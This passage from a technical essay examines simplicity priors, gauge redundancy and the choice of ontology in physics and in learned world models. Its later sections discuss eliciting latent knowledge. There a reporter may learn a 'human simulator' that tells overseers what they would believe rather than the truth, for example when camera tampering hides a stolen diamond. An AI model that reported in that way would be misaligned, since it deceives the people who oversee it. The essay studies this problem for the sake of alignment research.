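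Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different volumes around them, and the Bayesian learner may favour one. For example, suppose one program uses a single copy of an instruction and another takes a majority vote of three copies. If the machine misreads each copy with probability 0.01, the first fails 1% of the time and the second about 0.03%. The loss is flatter around a program that corrects errors, and Murfet and Troiani show that this puts an upper limit on its λ. So the learner can favour programs for their internal design as well as their predictions.

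### Random networks and simple functions

For small networks, researchers can measure P(f) directly. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) covers functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function can be written as a list of 128 output bits, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>) of them. The researchers drew random weights 100 million times for a network with 10 layers of 40 units. They estimated each resulting function's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for lists with repeated patterns.

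The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. This matches an upper bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had proposed for many kinds of input-output map:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}.$$

Here K̃(f) is the estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. The bound is inspired by the coding theorem, which doesn't itself apply because a network of fixed size isn't a universal machine. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) lists conditions for such a bias, including that the map is simple and nonlinear. The least understood condition excludes maps that behave like pseudorandom number generators.

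The shared symmetries can't explain this pattern. Each layer of 40 units has about 8 × 10<sup>47</sup> orderings, but this number is the same for almost every random parameter setting, so it cancels when we compare two functions.

The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2<sup>K</sup>, while the probability of each one falls like 2<sup>−K</sup>. A random network is therefore about equally likely to compute a function of any given complexity. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by increasing the spread of the random weights. With a spread of 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10<sup>25</sup> times more probable than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random networks mostly computed those.

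They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. For simple target functions, the networks with the larger spread made significantly more errors. For very complex targets, both kinds did badly. A learner that chose at random among the 2<sup>64</sup> functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports the same pattern for images. Networks with a larger spread generalised worse after training on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. But the spread also determines where training starts, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of volume from that of the training method.

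### Does training sample by volume?

Programmers train networks with gradient descent rather than by drawing random weights until some fit. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Programmers usually use a noisier version called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few examples at a time. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the volume hypothesis as the claim that, apart from the loss, relative volumes are the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces.

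The model y = abx shows why this need not be true. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. If training starts at a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 and the true slope is 0.5, it ends near a = 0.94 and b = 0.53 every time, rather than at a random point on the curve ab = 0.5. In this model the data determine the slope, but when the data are consistent with more than one function, the path of training can affect which one it finds. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a rival explanation of this kind, in which gradient methods converge to the solution with the smallest weights by some measure.

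According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample parameter settings in proportion to their Bayesian probability if its noise had the right strength and were the same everywhere and in every direction. Real training noise doesn't meet these conditions, so the question is how much the difference matters.

The best evidence that it matters little comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network on 10,000 MNIST digits to distinguish odd from even and recorded its answers on 100 other digits. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible lists of answers. They repeated the training a million times with different starting weights and compared the results with a million samples from an approximation to the Bayesian learner.

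The two samples shared 913 lists, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. The probabilities of the common lists typically agreed to within a factor of ten, and the average error rates were 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. But the approximation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and 100 test images describe a function only coarsely.

Peleg and Hein reached a different conclusion in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). They used "guess and check", which draws random weights and keeps only the networks that make no errors on the training data. With up to 32 training examples, these networks generalised worse than networks trained with SGD. Widening the networks improved the results of SGD but not of guess and check.

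*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that width can have this effect. Its networks multiply weight matrices together, as y = abx multiplies two numbers, and must reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. As the layers get wider, the entries of a random product become independent, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. Guess and check then does no better than ignoring the data. For two-layer networks, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small starting weights succeeds at any width.

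This effect begins to appear with a second unit. In y = (a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub>)x, a slope of 0 has about 2.2 times the volume of a slope of 0.5, and this ratio no longer grows as data is added. The two products can cancel in so many ways that setting both to zero has no special advantage.

Greater depth has the opposite effect from greater width. A product of many random matrices is usually close to a matrix of rank one, so if the true matrix has rank one, most of the parameter settings that fit the training data are nearly correct. Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance of failure is at most a constant divided by the depth. The theorem on width keeps the tolerance for training error fixed as the width grows, so it leaves open whether guess and check would work with a stricter tolerance.

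In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the experiments disagree because they used different amounts of data. Guess and check becomes too slow beyond a few dozen examples, so they used a method from statistical physics, a random walk through the weight settings that avoids accuracy levels it has visited often. This lets them estimate the volume of even very rare combinations of training and test accuracy. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The table gives the basic network's test accuracy in per cent on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images. The random column shows the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images.

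| Training images | MNIST: random | Gradient descent | SGD | Clothing: random | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

The advantage of gradient descent on MNIST fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5 as the data increased, although the gap for SGD on clothing rose slightly between 300 and 600 images. With 600 images, both forms of gradient descent were still 5 to 14 points ahead across all the networks tested. Volume therefore explains much of the generalisation in these networks, but not all of it. Nobody has made the same measurement for large networks with continuous weights.

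Redundancy might also affect training even if training doesn't sample parameter settings by volume. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* proves that symmetries create special settings, and that SGD tends to end up in them when its noise is large or when training penalises large weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reviews work in which noise draws training towards settings that act like smaller, simpler networks. But noise can't account for the remaining gap in the experiments by Pakman and colleagues, because gradient descent on the full data, which has no such noise, did better than SGD in 16 of their 18 comparisons.

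## Which ontology is favoured among theories that predict the same observations?

Experiments on neural networks score a learner by its outputs. Two networks that compute the same function therefore get the same score, as do two programs that print the same observations, even if one program stores the cube's edge bits and the other stores its face parities. This difference in what the programs store matters to anyone who wants to know which ontology a learner uses.

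### Odds that evidence cannot change

Bayes's theorem gives the odds between two hypotheses A and B after data D:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}.$$

If A and B give every possible observation the same probability, the last factor is always 1 and the odds remain equal to the prior odds. Suppose the edge model of the cube has a total weight of 2<sup>−30</sup> and the face model 2<sup>−33</sup>. The learner favours edges by eight to one before it has seen anything and still does after a million observations.

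Observations can overturn the prior's preference between theories that predict differently. A false theory might start with a 1,000-bit advantage, but if it gives each observed bit a probability of 1/2 while the true theory gives it 1, the advantage is gone after 1,000 observed bits. If two theories make the same predictions, observations never change their relative probability, so even a one-bit advantage is permanent.

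The usual defence of a simplicity prior is that it leads to good predictions. Sterkenburg argues that this defence is circular. The predictors that count as favouring simplicity are exactly those that mix all hypotheses of a certain computable kind, and the theorem about their success assumes that the data come from a source of the same kind. Even if the defence were sound, it would give no reason to prefer one ontology over another, because the rival theories all predict equally well.

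### How the choice of machine affects the verdict

Suppose one universal machine has a built-in instruction for combining the edges around a face, so that the edge law takes 20 bits and the face law 28. Another machine has the constraint on the face parities built in, so that the edge law takes 28 bits and the face law 20. If the data for the state take the same number of bits in each case, a learner with the first machine favours edges by 256 to 1 and a learner with the second favours faces by the same ratio, and no observation could show either learner to be wrong.

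The standard reply to worries about the choice of machine is that its effect wears off. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares a "natural" machine, on which an endless row of 0s is simpler than ten 0s followed by 1s, with a "gruesome" machine, on which it is more complicated. After ten 0s, learners using these machines may make different predictions, but their predictions almost surely converge as the data accumulate. The convergence theorem concerns the probabilities of observations. Whether the cube "really" has edge bits is not an observation, so two learners can come to make the same predictions while still favouring different ontologies.

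Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data, we can find a description language that gives them whatever relative lengths we like, by assigning the short strings to the hypotheses we prefer. Muhlstein's hypotheses are sequences of observations, so the edge and face models would count as a single hypothesis, but a designer can assign lengths in the same way to two programs with the same output. Later data can overturn the designer's preference between two sequences, but not between these two programs. Muhlstein also argues that no language is fundamentally the simplest, because whichever one we start with, every other language needs a translator and therefore looks more complicated.

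The invariance theorem doesn't prevent someone from choosing a machine to favour a particular formulation. As Sterkenburg points out, it only limits how much description lengths can differ between two machines we have already chosen. A dispute over ontology is about a handful of formulations of one theory, so it is open to this kind of manipulation.

Even sensible machines may disagree about which formulation is simpler. In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) quote Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable choices would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is small for the text of *War and Peace*, his example, but far too large for comparing two formulations of a law that takes a few dozen bits.

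Learners that could exist may not even converge in their predictions. They need a computable substitute for the universal prior, and Neth notes that any such substitute gives zero probability to some computable sequence. We can construct one by always choosing the next bit that is less probable under the substitute, or either bit if they are equally probable. If two substitutes rule out different sequences, there is some chance that shared evidence will drive them towards maximal disagreement.

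Neth describes one substitute that stops searching for short programs after a fixed time. A prior that penalises running time would move weight towards whichever ontology is quicker to compute, and away from short programs that try every equivalent setting.

### Is the reduced description shorter?

Leaving out conventions shortens the description of the cube's state from the twelve bits of the edge description to five. But a program also contains a law, which can become longer when the conventions are removed, so the whole program may not be shorter.

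The edge description allows all 4,096 settings, and one rule gives the parity of every face. In the face description, only 32 of the 64 combinations are possible, so a program can either store six parities and state the constraint, or store five and compute the sixth. Storing five means choosing a face to leave out, and any of the six would do, so the reduced description also contains a convention.

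The same thing happens on a large scale in the cubic grid with 100 corners along each side, where every small cube imposes its own constraint on its six faces.

| | Single cube | Large grid |
|---|---|---|
| Edge bits | 12 | 2,970,000 |
| Bits of convention among them | 7 | 999,999 |
| Face parities | 6 | 2,940,300 |
| Constraints on them | 1 | 970,299 |
| Bits that fix the state | 5 | 1,970,001 |

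The list of faces is only 1% shorter than the list of edges. A program can reduce it to 1,970,001 bits by storing only the parities of all upright faces and of the horizontal faces in the bottom layer. It then works upwards, computing the top of each small cube from the other five faces. The code for this is about as long as the gauge-fixing rule for the edges, and neither gets much longer as the grid grows. With these rules, the two descriptions need the same amount of data and differ by a few lines of code.

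The two descriptions differ more in how their parts are related. In the face description, the parity of a face in the top layer depends on 397 stored face bits, one at the bottom of its column and four for each of the 99 small cubes below it. In the edge description, it depends on four edges. The face description also needs the constraint as an extra postulate, and any law for how the parities change over time has to preserve it. Every edge setting satisfies the constraint, so the edge description doesn't need it as a law.

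Electromagnetism follows the same pattern. The potentials have four components at each point, one for V and three for **A**, while the electric and magnetic fields together have six. The redundant description therefore uses fewer numbers. The fields also have to obey two equations,

$$\nabla \cdot \mathbf{B} = 0, \qquad \nabla \times \mathbf{E} = -\frac{\partial \mathbf{B}}{\partial t},$$

which correspond to the constraint on the cube. They make up half of Maxwell's equations. If we derive the fields from potentials, both hold automatically, and a program can leave them out.

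An example with gloves shows how little physics this requires. Dewar (2019), in *Sophistication about Symmetries*, considers a theory with two axioms, that every glove is left-handed or right-handed and that none is both. Suppose it makes no difference which hand we call "left". The reduced theory mentions only whether two gloves match. Bradley and Weatherall (2025), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, list its axioms, and there are four:

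- every glove matches itself;
- if one glove matches another, the second matches the first;
- two gloves that match a third match each other;
- two gloves that both fail to match a third match each other.

For ten gloves, the original theory needs ten bits, one of which is a matter of convention. A table of which gloves match has 45 entries, 36 of which follow from the other nine by the axioms. A program could store just nine bits by comparing every other glove with glove 1, but the choice of glove 1 is arbitrary, so this amounts to gauge fixing.

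### What removing the potentials costs

A program with potentials can predict the Aharonov–Bohm phase shift by moving each beam of particles forward in small steps, using only the value of the vector potential **A** where the beam is. A program with only the fields needs the magnetic flux inside the solenoid, which the beams never enter. A program that instead stores sums of **A** around loops is also nonlocal, because each sum belongs to a whole loop.

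We can build a small version from a three-by-three block of squares with the middle one missing. It has 16 corners and 24 edges, with one bit on each edge. Flipping corners changes only convention and accounts for 15 of the 24 bits, so nine bits fix the state. The parities of the eight squares give eight of them, and the ninth is the parity of a loop around the hole. Suppose a charged particle changes sign whenever it moves along an edge with a 1. If we send it past the hole on both sides and compare the signs, we learn the ninth bit, even when all eight squares have even parity.

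The edge description handles this without new variables, because the particle's sign depends on the edge it is using. The face description needs both a variable that belongs to no square and a rule for applying it to routes that pass the hole on different sides.

*Gauge Symmetries, Symmetry Breaking, and Gauge-Invariant Approaches* (2021) counts a redundancy as surplus only if we can remove it and still describe physical states with local variables. On that definition the potentials are not surplus. A simplicity prior favours local laws only insofar as they are shorter, which they tend to be because one rule about a point and its neighbours applies everywhere. The advantage may still be small, since a nonlocal rule such as "add up the parities of all the squares between the two routes" takes only a few lines of code.

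### When the shortest program contains redundant variables

A program can contain redundant variables without containing arbitrary values for them. Bauwens and colleagues point out that for any optimal machine (one whose shortest programs are within a constant of the best possible length), there is a number c such that no object has more than c shortest programs. If a shortest program contained b bits that could take any value without affecting the output, there would be at least 2<sup>b</sup> shortest programs, so b can't exceed log<sub>2</sub> c. A shortest program for a very large grid therefore can't store every conventional bit. It may still store edges, as long as a rule sets their conventional bits.

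We can now say when it does. Let the law take a bits in redundant variables and a′ bits in invariant quantities, including any constraints. Let the gauge-fixing rule take g bits, and let the conventions take b bits if the program simply writes them out. Both versions need the same number of further bits for the state. The shortest program uses redundant variables if

$$a + \min(b, g) < a'.$$

In words, the redundancy has to save more code than it costs to settle the conventions.

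The universal prior favours redundant variables under a weaker condition. Summing over equivalent programs offsets the b bits of convention, so the redundant programs have more total weight than the reduced one whenever a is less than a′. Suppose a = 20, a′ = 25, g = 8 and b is larger than 8. Excluding the bits for the state, the reduced program is the shortest at 25 bits, and the shortest redundant program has 28. But the redundant programs together have 32 times the reduced program's weight.

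The favoured ontology therefore depends on how we read it off the prior. If we look only at the best program, the cube consists of faces. If we treat the whole weighted set of programs as the learner's belief, in line with Soares's suggestion that we live in many programs at once, then the learner gives edges a probability of about 97%. This belief is odd, because the learner is nearly certain that there are edges but permanently undecided about the bit on each of them, since each edge has a 1 in exactly half of the settings in every orbit.

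The weighted set of programs depends on the machine, just as the shortest program does. Bauwens and colleagues describe an optimal machine on which every output has exactly one program of each length above a minimum, so 128 equally short programs for the same parities could not exist on it. One also cannot tell from a learner's predictions how it divides its belief, as in Lang's example of the three hypotheses. Sterkenburg shows that this holds for the universal prior too, which one can write as a mixture with many different sets of weights. Sorting the programs into ontologies also requires a standard for when one program's variables translate into another's.

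### The debate about surplus structure

Philosophers of physics have argued about the same choice without simplicity priors. Weatherall (2015), in *Understanding Gauge*, lists names they have given to gauge freedom, including "surplus structure", "superfluous structure" and Earman's "descriptive fluff". These names suggest that we should get rid of gauge freedom. Fletcher (2018), in *On Surplus Structure Arguments*, describes the usual form of the argument, which is that if an otherwise similar theory lacks the superfluous element, we should adopt that theory.

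Gueguen (2019), in *On Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, objects that this rule is impractical because what counts as relevant structure depends on what we want theories to do. For example, Bradley and Weatherall observe that somebody with Kant's intuitions may think a glove alone in the universe would still be either left or right, which the reduced theory can't express. The symmetry alone doesn't show that the labels are redundant, because that also depends on which facts we want the theory to be able to state. Bradley and Weatherall add that a reduced theory may not exist in every case, and that there is no known procedure for finding one.

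Dewar proposes to keep the formalism and change what it means, an approach he calls sophistication. We still use the words "left" and "right" but count a world with two left gloves and one right glove as the same situation as its mirror image. *Same-diff?* (2021) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The external way is to declare symmetry-related models equivalent, and the internal way is to find a structure they share. For the beads on a wire, we could declare all shifted lists of positions equivalent, or describe the wire from the outset as a line with no marked origin.

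*Same-diff?* suggests that declaring models equivalent may be too easy, since we can do it for any theory with a symmetry. The internal version requires us to take less on trust. *Kinematics and Cosmic Conspiracies* explains that when two models differ only in which element of a set plays which role, it is natural to treat them as one state of affairs, provided we deny that individuals have an identity beyond their properties and relations.

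Bradley and Weatherall doubt that internal sophistication is a separate option. In Dewar's glove example, a symmetry that calls for reduction connects models that the theory treats as different, whereas the symmetries he discusses in field theories can connect models that the theory already treats as equivalent. They argue that general relativity and the modern geometric version of gauge theory are already reduced theories by the standard of the glove example. March and Read (2025) defend the distinction with a definition that refers to two theories, a map between them and a set of symmetries. Bradley and Weatherall reply that recent attempts of this kind either have the same problems as Dewar's account or address a different question.

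In terms of a simplicity prior, the two sides disagree about how to treat programs with redundant variables. Demanding elimination is like admitting only programs that use invariant quantities. Dewar's approach is like adding up the weights of all equivalent programs, which lets a learner keep a short law with redundant variables without a penalty for specifying the conventions. Neither side argues in these terms, and Dewar defends the extra formalism on the grounds that it helps with explanation. The cube example supports his view to some extent, since the edges explain a constraint that has to be assumed in the face description.

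Others hold that the redundancy is indispensable. Gomes says physicists use gauge theories because redundancy helps them build models and because they need it to couple subsystems. The block of squares with a hole shows how coupling can require it. If we cut the ring of eight squares into two strips of four, four parities fix the state of each strip. That makes eight bits, but the ring has nine. The ninth bit depends on how the strips fit together. If we flip both corners at one of the cuts in one strip only, the edge at the cut keeps its bit and no square changes parity, but the loop around the hole changes from even to odd.

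Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, use magnetic monopoles to make a general argument of this kind. A monopole would be a source of magnetic field with only one magnetic pole. No single potential can describe its field on a whole sphere around it, so physicists use two, one that leaves out the sphere's south pole and another that leaves out its north pole. Where the two overlap, they differ by a gauge transformation, which assigns a point on a circle to each place. The number of times this point goes around the circle as we travel once around the equator equals the monopole's charge.

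The gauge transformation thus records how the local descriptions join up. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a theory that includes such fields and builds them from local pieces needs more than equivalence classes of potentials in each region.

Nobody has found a magnetic monopole, which weakens the paper's monopole argument in the case of electromagnetism. *Why surplus structure is not superfluous* replies that physicists use similar solutions, such as vortices in condensed matter, to make predictions. The Aharonov–Bohm effect would be a better example because experiments have confirmed it, but the monopole argument is about magnetic fields and doesn't cover a region where the field is zero.

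Bradley and Weatherall (2019), in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument*, accept the conclusion but reject the word "surplus". They consider using arrows in a plane to represent compass directions. If the plane has no lengths or angles, any arrow can stand for north, and any arrow not parallel to it can stand for east. If the plane has angles, east must be perpendicular to north. Adding structure to a description leaves less freedom in how to use it, so a description with a lot of freedom has little structure.

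They apply this to the potentials. The formulation that can describe monopoles has no preferred reference point on the circle at each place. The one that can't describe them adds such a point everywhere, which some fields don't allow. On this view, a preference for less structure favours the gauge freedom. The two camps agree about which formulation to use, and the word "surplus" wouldn't affect a simplicity prior either, because the prior would depend on the number of bits needed to state each formulation.

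### Idle structure

Bradley and Weatherall contrast gauge freedom with an example they credit to James Ladyman. Suppose we model a gas of colourless particles as billiard balls, and then paint the balls. The colours don't affect the collisions. Models with different colours are different according to the theory, although they represent the same gas.

Suppose a theory describes 100 balls, each red or blue, and the colours are idle structure, which means they don't affect the predicted observations. Specifying each ball's colour takes 100 bits, and the code that introduces the colours and keeps track of them takes another ten. The 100 bits behave like conventions, because there are 2<sup>100</sup> colourings and summing over them cancels the penalty for specifying one. Nothing cancels the penalty for the ten bits of code, so the theory with colours has 1/1,024 of the weight of the theory without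 them. If every ball were red according to the theory, there would be only one colouring.

Redundant variables such as edge bits also need code, but they can shorten the law by at least as much. If we delete the edges, we have to add a constraint, but we can delete the colours without changing the rest of the program. Unless the machine has colours built in, the coloured theory is less favoured than the colourless one, whether we compare single programs or weighted sets of programs.

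The penalty is permanent but finite. However many collisions a learner observes, it will always give the coloured theory about a thousandth of the weight of its rival. Penalising each idle addition also doesn't rule out idle structure in general. For example, Rathmanner and Hutter's padded programs together have as much weight as the original.

It can be hard to tell whether part of a theory is idle. Hendrik Lorentz explained the behaviour of moving bodies with an ether whose state of rest no experiment could detect, and Einstein's special relativity makes the same predictions without an ether. The philosopher John Norton has suggested that when two theories make the same predictions, we can often treat one as having surplus structure and regard the two as the same theory. Bradley replies in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz* that this misunderstands the ether's role in Lorentz's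 theory. If Bradley is right, we couldn't delete the state of rest without rewriting other parts of the theory, so it would not be idle in the sense used here.

### Code length and what a theory says exists

All of these comparisons assume that the length of a program is a good measure of the simplicity of the world it describes. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, a blog post, disputes this. According to the post, we call a theory simple when it posits few kinds of things and its laws are uniform. Code length measures syntax, which probably correlates with this kind of simplicity but isn't the same thing. For example, the edge and face models posit quite different things, but their lengths may differ by only a few bits, and which is shorter can depend on the machine.

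The prior proposed in the post has two levels. The learner first divides its belief equally among fundamental ontologies, then divides each ontology's share among the specific hypotheses it allows. If an ontology allows many hypotheses, each one gets a smaller share on average, so the prior penalises complicated theories without any rule about code length.

For the cube, this gives the edge and face models a probability of 1/2 each. Each of the 4,096 edge settings gets 1/8,192, and each of the 32 face states gets 1/64. The 128 edge settings in an orbit also add up to 1/64, so the proposal doesn't penalise the edge model for its conventions, but it doesn't help us choose between the models either. The odds are even because we counted two ontologies. If we listed "six faces with a constraint" and "five faces and a rule for the sixth" separately, the face models would have a combined probability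 of 2/3.

The post admits that it has no clear rule for this. Its example is the astronomy of Ptolemy and Copernicus, which we could treat as two theories or as two versions of the theory that planets move in circles. One commenter points out that we could build a universal machine to suit almost any ontology, such as one whose programs are descriptions of causal networks. Code length on that machine would measure simplicity in terms of causes. The post's author is open to a compromise of this sort, in which the learner uses a language that makes it easy to state what a hypothesis says about the world. Code length would then measure the simplicity of what the hypothesis says, but somebody would have to choose the ontology before the learner could start.

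## How does redundancy affect the search for a human concept in a model?

If nobody chooses a learner's ontology in advance, people who want to use its world model have to find their own concepts in it afterwards. Redundant variables complicate this search because they can allow several equally good translations between the learner's ontology and the human one, and because a pointer that reads a concept correctly may rely on a convention that later changes.

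### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent can face this problem with its own goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum theory, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and the goal has no definite meaning until someone translates it into the new model's terms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Designers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, but he objects that designers care about the world and that the agent might manipulate its inputs.

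His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the model from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The method looks for a map φ that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

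To judge φ, de Blanc adds a second map from the old model to the new, which he writes φ<sup>−1</sup> although it may not be an exact inverse. Let T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> and T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> be tables of the probabilities with which action x moves the old and new models between states. With good maps, either model can simulate the other:

$$T_1^x \approx \varphi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\varphi, \qquad T_0^x \approx \varphi\,T_1^x\,\varphi^{-1}.$$

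The first formula maps a new state into the old model, applies the action there, and maps the result back. The models' predictions about observations should also match after mapping. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and looks for the maps with the smallest total divergence.

He tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The search found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. The best map from ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. After translation, only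 the right end had any value, which is the desired result.

### Symmetries and the number of correct maps

De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels on their states. If the models have the same structure, he also wants the map to be an isomorphism, a one-to-one match that preserves every transition and observation. These requirements conflict if the models have a symmetry, a case he doesn't discuss.

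Suppose both models describe a ring of four rooms that look alike, and the agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise. Turning the ring by one room changes no transition or observation, so there are four isomorphisms between the models, each with a total divergence of zero. A map that ignores labels has to give each room a probability of 1/4, so it isn't one-to-one. If the agent's goal was to stand in room 1, the four isomorphisms send that goal to four different rooms, and the map that ignores labels leaves the agent indifferent between the rooms.

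If φ is a correct map and σ is a symmetry of the new model, applying σ first and then φ gives another correct map. For example, suppose a person and an AI both model the cube with twelve edge bits. Matching each edge with its counterpart is a correct map, and so is making any of the 128 distinct changes of convention before matching. All 128 maps agree about every face parity, but for any single edge, 64 of them give a 0 and 64 give a 1.

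This ambiguity is harmless for invariant concepts such as "the top face is odd". It leaves "this edge has a 1" undetermined, but there is no fact about the world to get wrong. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for the ring, because its rooms may differ in ways that matter to the person who set the goal, such as which one contains a bed, even though neither model records the difference. More observations of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity, but a single labelled example of the agent in room 1 would.

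Recent work on neural networks describes similar limits. According to *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), the variables behind the data cannot be recovered perfectly because some symmetries, such as the rotation of a Gaussian distribution, cannot be resolved, so the paper's goal is recovery up to a linear map. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) finds that internal activity can be arranged in many ways in networks that compute the same function, and that suitable constraints make the arrangement unique again.

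*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) calls a quantity identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is constant within each class and differs between classes. The list of six face parities meets this definition on the cube, with orbits as the classes. A trained network can be more ambiguous than its known symmetries imply. In small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several incompatible algorithms, and several locations for each, that passed the same strict causal tests.

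### Translators and simulators

People face the same problem when they want to question an AI about what it predicts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what a camera will show after a given series of actions. If a robber is going to steal the diamond and fake the camera's picture, the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but a person who sees only the picture would think the diamond was safe.

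The proposed solution is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's internal state. A reporter is thus a learned pointer. People provide the correct answers for cases that are simple enough for them to judge, and hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

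- The direct translator converts the predictor's state into human concepts. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator searches for the diamond and checks whether its position is inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they get the same training score. They give different answers when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator gets a better score because it reproduces those mistakes.

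Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this. They consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. They show that a training method that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest agent. The proof assumes that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so the difficulty exists even when their ontologies match.

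One response is to train with evaluators of varying reliability. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a language model during training how reliable its overseer is, then asking it in deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal overseer. Another response is to choose among agents that perform equally well in training, for example by preferring those with shorter descriptions. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such a method, because the method is no longer indifferent between those agents.

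### Choosing the pointer by its length

A learner first uses a simplicity prior to choose a world model that fits the observations. With that model fixed, somebody uses the prior again to choose a pointer that fits the labels people have provided. A model chosen for being short may need a long pointer.

Christiano and colleagues give an argument for penalising complex reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The length of the human simulator depends only on the human model, but the translator may need more code as the predictor describes the world in more detail, first as solid objects, then as molecules, atoms and fields. At some point the translator becomes longer than the human simulator.

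The cube shows how the pointer depends on the model's form even when the model's size hardly changes. The table shows how many stored bits a pointer must combine to find the parity of a top face. The large grid has 100 corners along each side.

| Model | Bits the pointer combines |
|---|---|
| Cube, twelve edges | 4 |
| Cube, six faces | 1 |
| Cube, five faces, with the top face left out | 5 |
| Large grid, all edges | 4 |
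| Large grid, faces without repetition | 397 |

In the cube's face model, the pointer reads one bit or five, depending on which face the programmer happened to leave out. In the large grid, a loop can collect the 397 face bits, so code length differs far less than the number of bits read. Removing the conventions still makes the concept harder to find, and a prior over world models alone does not account for that.

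### A pointer that works in only one gauge

Redundant variables can also make a simplicity prior favor the wrong pointer. The corners of the cube's top face are A, B, C and D in order, with E, F, G and H directly below them. Suppose the model fixes the gauge as before, by setting to 0 seven edges that together connect all eight corners, here AB, BC and CD on the top face and the four vertical edges.

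The parity of the top face is the XOR of AB, BC, CD and DA. Since the first three are always 0, DA alone gives the right answer. Someone who labels all 32 states and looks for the shortest pointer that fits will find "read DA". If naming an edge takes 4 bits, the XOR of all four edges takes 16, so a simplicity prior gives the shortcut 2^12 = 4,096 times as much weight.

Suppose the model switches to a gauge that sets DA, rather than AB, to 0. This could happen when someone retrains the model or replaces it with another that makes the same predictions. The table shows the state in which the top and bottom faces are odd and the four side faces are even.

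| | First gauge | Second gauge |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 0 | 1 |
| BC | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 |
| DA | 1 | 0 |
| EF | 0 | 1 |
| HE | 1 | 0 |
| The other six edges | 0 | 0 |
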